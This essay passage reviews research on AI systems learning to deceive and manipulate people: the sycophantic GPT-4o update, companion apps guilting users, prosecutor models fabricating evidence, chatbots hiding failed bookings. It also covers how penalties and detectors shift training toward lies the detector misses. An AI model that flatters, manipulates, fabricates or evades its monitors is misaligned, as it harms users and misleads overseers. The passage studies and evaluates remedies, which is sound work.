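Sabour and colleagues tested whether a list of tactics helps a model that is already trying to manipulate. Their results don't show that a hidden aim is enough without technique, because even without the list, GPT-4o had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider her vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The neutral version also recommended different options, so some of the large gap between it and the others reflects what GPT-4o recommended rather than how it argued. We don't know how many people would have chosen badly if an AI had argued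 honestly for the same harmful option.

GPT-4o's instructions included a promise of 100 points for getting someone to pick the target option and 50 for any other harmful choice. The points existed only in that text, and nobody trained the model on the results, so they were not a reward in the reinforcement learning sense.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations that look manipulative are the ones that change beliefs. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example on loneliness or investing. For some of them, the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or beneficial. The researchers measured a relevant belief before and after the conversation, then scored the conversations with several existing tests for manipulation and persuasion. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with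 how far the belief moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

This agrees with the Google DeepMind results but adds little independent support. The median change was close to zero, and individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The analysis also counted movement in either direction, so a manipulation attempt that backfired would have looked as effective as one that worked.

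Another result from the same data is more relevant to a system that learns. Four language models, given a transcript and the person's starting belief, predicted the change in belief with correlations of about 0.4. Earlier, a correlation of 0.22 was enough to make a reward model useful for choosing among 100 appeals. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because the models in this study had the person's replies, while a reward model has to score a message before anyone has answered it. They also had the starting belief, which limits which way the belief can move if it is near the end of the scale. Still, the result suggests that conversations contain usable information about who was persuaded, even when tests for manipulation detect nothing.

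Together, these experiments provide little evidence that telling a model to manipulate makes it much more effective. This is weaker evidence against the third premise than it may seem, because a model told to manipulate uses whatever tactics it expects to work, including some that backfire, while a model that learned from people's reactions would drop the tactics that fail.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

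None of the last three studies trained a model on people's reactions. The first study of political conversations did so with its reward model, and Dezfouli and colleagues did so with their games. Both tested the result on new people. The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an update to ChatGPT.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

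OpenAI had used people's reactions at two stages. In training, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Before the release, it let a small number of users try the new version in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the A/B test results were good.

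OpenAI thinks the new reward probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

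OpenAI trained the model on real users' reactions, and the model became more flattering, but the company has only an informed suspicion that the two are linked. To test it, OpenAI would have to compare the update with a version that had all the other changes but not the new reward, and its account gives no such comparison. The suspicion is credible partly because training on simulated approval had a similar effect on Williams and colleagues' political chatbot.

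A thumbs-up does not show whether flattery deceived the user. A user who is told that her reckless business plan is brilliant might believe it and press thumbs-up, which rewards a deceptive appeal. She might also press it because she enjoys the compliment, without believing it. OpenAI did not report how many users came to believe anything false.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. A farewell gives the app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

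The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. The apps gave emotionally manipulative replies to 37% of 1,200 farewells. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss or described the chatbot physically holding the user back.

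In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies like these increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That could still mean a fairly short exchange, since people normally write little or nothing after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The same tactics made them more inclined to quit the app and criticize it.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that the companies have a motive, because most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or purchases, which all depend on people using them. A motive doesn't show how the behaviour arose. If a company trained its chatbot to maximise engagement, the chatbot may have learned from users that clinging works. But a designer could equally have written the behaviour into the instructions, or the model could have picked it up from romantic fiction. On some apps, users write the characters themselves.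 Learning from reactions is therefore only suspected here, and on weaker grounds than at OpenAI. Comparing a chatbot's farewells before and after training on engagement would be a good test, but would need access to the company's models.

If an app did learn this way, and success were measured by the messages a user sends right after saying goodbye, an angry user's complaints would count as a success. If success were measured by whether she still had the app months later, the app might learn to let people end the conversation.

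Many of these replies also manipulate without clearly deceiving. A chatbot that asks a user to stay may be playing on her guilt, but the request is obvious to her. If it says it suffers when she leaves, and she stays because she believes it, the case for calling this deception is stronger, provided the claim is false.

### Reach, attention and competing messages

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but doubts that this will lead to great influence. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

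Researchers paid participants for their attention, so the experiments did not test whether an AI could attract it. Participants in the expert comparison typically spent 14 minutes discussing a policy that somebody else had chosen. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped to run that research, says it is unclear to what extent people would have such long conversations outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness.

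An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 voters. If one in 200 agrees to talk to its chatbot, and the chatbot persuades one in ten of those, the campaign gains 50 votes. An advertisement that half of the voters see, and that persuades one viewer in a thousand, gains just as many, even though the chatbot is 100 times as persuasive. Real estimates suggest that chatbots have a moderate advantage. Simon cites a calculation by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods.

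Rival messages could reduce the effect further. Jones and Bergen suggest that if both candidates use equally good chatbots, their gains in votes may largely cancel out. Voters could still end up misinformed, however. If one campaign falsely persuades people that its opponent takes bribes, and the other spreads an equally effective lie in return, neither gains votes, but voters now hold two false beliefs.

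The argument about attention applies well to a campaign or a charity that has to approach strangers, but much less to a company that runs a chatbot, because users come to it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. OpenAI did not have to win its users' attention for its flattering update to reach them. These conversations are also private, so a rival or a journalist would not normally see a false claim in order to answer it.

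But a company that already has people's attention may not want to change their politics, and is more likely to record whether they approve of the replies, come back or pay. If its system learned to deceive, we should expect flattery, exaggerated affection or misleading sales advice more than propaganda. The two product cases above fit this, but they are weak evidence because there are only two and neither clearly shows how the behaviour arose.

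A charity or a fraudster may not need to change anyone's mind for long. Simon's point that established views are hard to shift applies more strongly to elections, where a voter has to stay persuaded until polling day, than to donations and purchases, which can take only a few minutes.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their experiments, and 2,782 rated their opinions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

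The participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later. Having talked to the AI or to a canvasser made no detectable difference to how much of it they gave. Although the effect had faded, the first gifts had already gone to Save the Children.

A single conversation that has mostly worn off after ten months may be a poor guide to a chatbot that someone uses every day. If each conversation moves a person's opinion by *m* points, and a share *s* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the total after many conversations approaches

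*m* / (1 − *s*).

With one conversation every ten months and *s* at 0.14, roughly the share of the effect that remained at the follow-up, the total would settle only 16% above the effect of a single conversation. If people talked often enough for *s* to be 0.9 (an invented figure), the total would approach ten times that effect. That is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that every conversation works as well as the first. Someone who has heard an argument before may have a reply ready, and an opinion already at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 more points. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

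### Whether people learn to resist

People might also come to recognise the tactics. Companion app users who get angry at a clinging farewell and want to leave have clearly noticed something. But a person can learn to resist a false claim only if she finds out that it was false, and the experiments suggest that people often don't. Participants have failed to tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, and in Sabour and colleagues' study, between 76% and 87% of the people GPT-4o was trying to manipulate still found it helpful. Those who discussed emotional problems seemed to become slightly more likely, not less, to make harmful choices as they went on, though that trend could easily be due to chance, and each person faced only three problems.

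Knowing that a message came from an AI doesn't seem to help people resist it much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Carrella and colleagues found much the same for warnings about tailored ads. Knowledge of the subject offers slightly more protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

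Resistance can also change what a system learns. If donors come to distrust midnight deadlines, emails with deadlines will raise less money and the charity's program will send fewer of them. It will keep the false claims that donors have not yet learned to recognise. Donors who can't check the claims may then become suspicious of all appeals, and honest charities would lose money too. The program would record lower donations, but its data wouldn't show that its own earlier false claims had contributed.

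## Whether the deception can be removed or prevented

Developers can change the training so that false claims no longer score well, or base rewards on people's later, better-informed reactions. Governments can restrict which techniques companies use and which feelings they measure. Researchers have tested several changes to training, with mixed results.

### Instructions and honest examples

Wei and colleagues, whose models learned to invent evidence against Old Bailey defendants, tried giving the models stricter instructions that defined all 42 persuasion tactics and banned 11. Four of the banned tactics distort facts, for example by inventing evidence, and seven coerce the juror, for example by dictating what to believe.

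The researchers also had the models imitate honest games before reinforcement learning. A model argued 200 of the training cases, and the researchers kept only the 614 games in which an automated judge found no banned tactic. In one version, each model imitated its own honest games, and in another it imitated those of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. The table shows how much each remedy reduced the number of banned tactics per game before reinforcement learning.

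| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean games | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | −45.1% | −16.4% |

Most of the improvement disappeared once training rewarded only the juror's belief, although models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer banned tactics than models that had not. In some games, a model correctly listed the tactics its instructions prohibited in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument.

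The selection formula suggests why starting with fewer deceptive appeals helps so little. In the earlier example, ideal training raised the deceptive share of appeals from 2% to 53%. If honest examples had first cut that 2% by 45%, to 1.1%, the same training would still have raised it to 38%.

### Penalties and their price

In the next remedy, Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each banned tactic that the automated judge found in a game. The prosecutor would gain the same amount by raising the probability of guilt by 30 percentage points. The table shows the changes after 200 steps of training.

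| Model and preparation | Banned tactics per game | Shift in the juror's belief |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, instructions | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's games | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's games | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The models became more persuasive and used fewer banned tactics, so training for persuasion doesn't have to increase deception. But training on belief alone increased the shift in belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, so the penalty seems to have removed more than half of the possible gain. This comparison is rough, because the models trained on belief alone had different instructions and trained for half as long. A company competing for customers might not accept a loss of persuasiveness that large. With GPT-5.4-mini's examples as well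 as the penalty, the small models balanced persuasion against misconduct about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did.

The totals also overstate how well the remedy reduced deception, because most of the reduction was in coercive tactics. Distortions of fact were harder to remove, possibly because the penalty depended only on whether a tactic appeared in a game. A prosecutor who had already invented one witness could invent five more without further penalty. Wei and colleagues did not test a penalty for each fabrication.

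The same automated judge imposed the penalties and measured the improvement, so the models might have learned to deceive in ways it doesn't detect. The human check described earlier is some evidence against this, because it included games from models halfway through penalty training, but it was too small to rule out a modest amount of undetected deception.

### Why a penalty is only as good as its detector

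If a false claim adds *g* to the score, the penalty is λ, and the detector catches a share *d* of such claims, the claim's average advantage over an honest one is

*g* − λ*d*.

This ignores false alarms, which would also penalise some honest appeals. With *g* at 0.2 and λ at 0.3, lying lowers the average reward only if the detector catches more than two thirds of the lies. Some lies are harder to catch than others, and training favours the ones the detector misses.

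In an invented example, 1.8% of a model's appeals contain obvious lies and 0.2% contain subtle ones. The detector catches 95% of the obvious lies and 20% of the subtle ones. An obvious lie then scores 0.085 lower than an honest appeal on average, and a subtle one scores 0.14 higher. The table shows the result of ideal training with β, the weight on staying close to the original model, set to 0.05.

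| Share of appeals | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Obvious lies | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Subtle lies | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| All lies | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Lies that the detector catches | 1.75% | 0.95% |

Detected lies fall by almost half, even though the actual number of lies rises by more than three quarters. A developer who relied on the detector would conclude that the model had become more honest. The penalty is still worth having, because without it lies would make up 53% of appeals.

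The detector also needs facts to check claims against. At the Old Bailey, the automated judge had the full list of evidence, so it could identify that a witness did not exist. A program that reads only the charity's midnight email, however capable, can't determine whether the matching donor exists. It would need the charity's records of its agreements with donors.

If checking every email against the records costs too much, the charity could check a random 5% and make the penalty more than 20 times what a lie gains, so that the average penalty outweighs the gain. But if a round has 2,000 versions and 2% of them contain false claims, the charity would catch only about two of the 40 false versions. The program would therefore learn slowly, and mostly from lies that went unpunished.

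### Models that recognise a lie and still tell it

Training on belief alone had made the prosecutors worse at recognising their own fabrications. Wei and colleagues tried to restore that ability by also having the models judge, during reinforcement learning, whether a statement in the middle of a trial was true.

The false statements included the models' own fabrications, which averaged about 10 words. Real items of evidence averaged about 33, so a model could have classified statements as true or false by their length. To prevent this, the researchers added real items with one detail changed, which were false, and reworded items, which were true.

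The models became nearly perfect at identifying fabrications, but used about as many banned tactics per game as before. The additional task rewarded them for recognising a false statement when asked about one, while the main reward still depended on moving the juror. Training with penalties reduced the use of banned tactics but did little to improve recognition of fabrications. Hallucination therefore cannot have been the main obstacle to honesty in these games, since a model that can identify a lie also needs an incentive not to tell it.

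### Filters and safety data

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' approval. They tried using GPT-4o-mini to reject harmful conversations before the chatbots could learn from them, including conversations the users had liked. They varied GPT-4o-mini's instructions and the threshold for rejection. In one version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do.

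Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of it worked best in every setting. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, which avoided mentioning the error. GPT-4o-mini missed much of this steering, although its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors from users as an example of deception.

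The therapy and political chatbots became harmful for a different reason. The filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbots still learned to produce such conversations from the borderline ones that remained. User approval was probably highest for the most indulgent replies that the filter allowed, and the chatbots became more indulgent than their examples. A current model would probably filter better than GPT-4o-mini, the 2024 model used as the filter. But the chatbots were also old and small, and stronger ones might find subtler ways to please users.

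Williams and colleagues also mixed in standard safety data, which consists of good and bad replies to a wide range of requests. The data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Such general examples may have taught the chatbot little about the particular users who approved only when it behaved badly.

### Tests that miss the change

The safety data did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. One test measures whether the model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong answer. Another measures whether its comments on an argument, poem or mathematical solution become kinder when the user claims to have written it. A third scores the model's sentence completions for toxic language.

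Even chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same on these tests as they had before that training. A chatbot that encourages a gambler to keep playing may still answer quiz questions correctly and write politely.

Questioning the model directly may not help either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy chatbot whether recommending substance use was ever excusable. It said no, yet it encouraged drug use when the user's notes implied that the user was gullible. The researchers also had the chatbot write out its reasoning before each reply. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as being for the user's benefit, so someone who read only the stated motive could mistake it for kindness. Such reasoning also may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

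A better test would use the kinds of conversation the model was trained on. Another language model could usually identify the harm in these conversations when it was blatant, as in the therapy conversations, but often missed it in the booking and advice tasks. Normally only the developer has the training conversations, so it is hard for anyone outside the company to run such a test.

### Rewarding later judgements

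People often discover a deception after they have approved of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *RLHS* whether asking people for their judgement after they know the consequences would remove the incentive to deceive.

Researchers trained Llama models as shopping assistants. A simulated customer wanted a particular feature, such as an 8K television, and only the assistant had the full product details. In ordinary training, the customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose, but the assistant learned to make false claims about products, in one case describing two televisions as 8K when neither was.

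In Liang and colleagues' alternative, hindsight simulation, a language model simulated the purchase and told the customer whether the product met her requirement before she rated the assistant. An immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the assistant can inflate. A false promise no longer raises the rating if she sees the simulated outcome first, because that outcome depends on the product.

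They then tested the two kinds of assistant on 200 people, with half using each kind. Participants chose whether to make an imaginary purchase and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the assistant again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
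| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The usefulness score was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. Before the outcome, the two assistants had almost the same rating, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The experiment covered only ten shopping scenarios with pre-written replies, so it provides little evidence about longer conversations or serious decisions. But it is one of the few tests in which a remedy for deception in training also helped real people.

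Waiting for real outcomes would slow learning and require more data. A service that updates its model daily on immediate ratings makes 365 updates a year, whereas one that waits a month before each update makes about 12. Later ratings are also noisier, because they reflect other things that have happened to the person. If this doubles their variance, the service needs twice as many ratings to detect the same difference, and if only half of the customers reply, it needs to ask four times as many people. Customers who feel cheated may also leave without replying, which would make the deceptive assistant look better than it was.

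Simulating the outcome avoids the wait but requires a simulator that has the relevant facts. Liang and colleagues could tell customers whether a television was 8K because the product data contained the answer. A donor to the charity would never learn from experience that the matching donor did not exist. If the program asked her a year later, she might still believe the story and rate it highly. Later judgements remove the incentive to deceive only when the person learns the truth before giving them.

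### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has three prohibitions relevant to this kind of system. The first two apply to selling, supplying or using an AI system, so they can cover both the developer of a chatbot and a company that uses it.

| Provision | What the system does | Other conditions | Exception within the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing informed choice; leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made; causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm | None |
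| Article 5(1)(b) | Exploits vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation | Materially distorts behaviour; causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm | None |
| Article 5(1)(f) | Infers emotions at work or in education | No need to show distortion or harm | Medical or safety reasons |

Article 5(1)(b) lists fewer vulnerabilities than a system could learn to exploit. It covers poverty, so it could apply to an assistant that uses a customer's lack of money to talk her out of a refund, provided the harm is significant. It does not mention gullibility or loneliness, or a person's favourite colour, which Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to use as a cue. A chatbot that targets gullible people could still come under Article 5(1)(a).

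The rule on emotions would prevent an employer from using a camera to find out which messages frighten staff. Elsewhere, recognising emotions is generally legal, though the Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires risk management and human oversight. The Act defines emotion recognition systems as ones that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a program that reads only the wording of a donor's reply is probably not covered. More importantly, the charity's program can learn from donations without inferring any emotion.

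The Act has wider exemptions for research. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, they cover systems developed solely for scientific research and most development work before a product reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. The charity therefore could not exempt its emails by calling them an experiment.

These prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August that year. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authorities. About a year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them and that responsibility was divided among many national bodies.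 A later amendment prohibits two more practices from 2 December 2026, according to the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, but these concern intimate images and child sexual abuse material, not persuasion.

### Applying the law to deception that nobody intended

The European Commission says in its guidelines that Article 5(1)(a) can apply even if no human intended the system to manipulate or deceive anyone. It gives the example of a system that learns deceptive techniques through reinforcement learning because they improve its performance. It also reads "purposefully" as applying only to manipulative techniques, so a deceptive technique need not be purposeful. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read the article differently.

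On the Commission's reading, the midnight email meets most of the conditions. The charity uses an AI system that presents false information, and some people give only because of it. Because the prohibition covers a technique's effect as well as its objective, the director could not avoid the prohibition by showing that she only wanted donations. An authority would still have to show a plausible causal link between the false claim and people's decisions. The program's test results could help show this link if two of its emails had differed only in that claim.

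According to the Commission, a system that incidentally produces a false statement may not count as using a deceptive technique, especially if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and nobody uses it in a sensitive area such as health. This could protect the charity if the midnight claim had appeared only once. It would be harder to call the claim incidental after the program had repeatedly selected it because it raised money.

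The email would probably fall outside the prohibition, which requires significant harm. Losing £20 is not a significant financial harm for most people, and the Commission says that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. Article 5 could therefore cover a system that ruins a few people but not one that takes a little money from each of a million. Other laws, such as fraud laws, would still apply to the charity.

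The therapy chatbot is a much clearer case. Encouraging a dependent user to take drugs could seriously damage her health, and the Commission's guidelines give a similar example of a well-being chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and steers them into dangerous exercise. The prohibition covers that chatbot even if its provider never intended this, because the provider failed to take appropriate preventive measures.

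This gives developers a reason to test for the behaviour before release, but the tests they use may not find it. A company could run the standard tests for flattery and toxic language in good faith and still release a chatbot that harms 2% of its users. The authorities and courts would have to decide whether those tests count as appropriate measures, and they have little precedent to go on.

### The cost of a ban on learning from reactions

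A law could go further and ban systems from learning from people's reactions at all. That would stop the charity's program from finding the midnight email but also prevent many useful experiments. Wei and colleagues cite research in which language models encouraged charitable giving and helped people stay engaged with mindfulness exercises.

Suppose a clinic sends two accurate reminders about cancer screening, each to a random half of its patients, and finds that 60% attend after one and 62% after the other (both figures are invented). If it then sends the better reminder to 100,000 people, about 2,000 more will attend than with the other. The clinic has learned from people's behaviour as the charity did, but without deceiving anyone.

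A ban could also make some deception harder to find. The charity can ask readers what they think will happen to their money and discover that they misunderstand an honest email. Liang and colleagues' method also depends on reactions, because customers have to say what they think of the assistant after learning the facts.

The charity could instead restrict its program to statements that staff have checked, and let it learn only how to arrange and present them. The program could then test whether a photograph or a deadline helps, but it could not make up a matching donor. Staff would have much less to check than if they read 2,000 emails in every round, since many of the emails would use the same facts. The restriction would not prevent every deceptive appeal, because the program could still learn to tell one child's true story in a way that leads donors to think their money will go to her.
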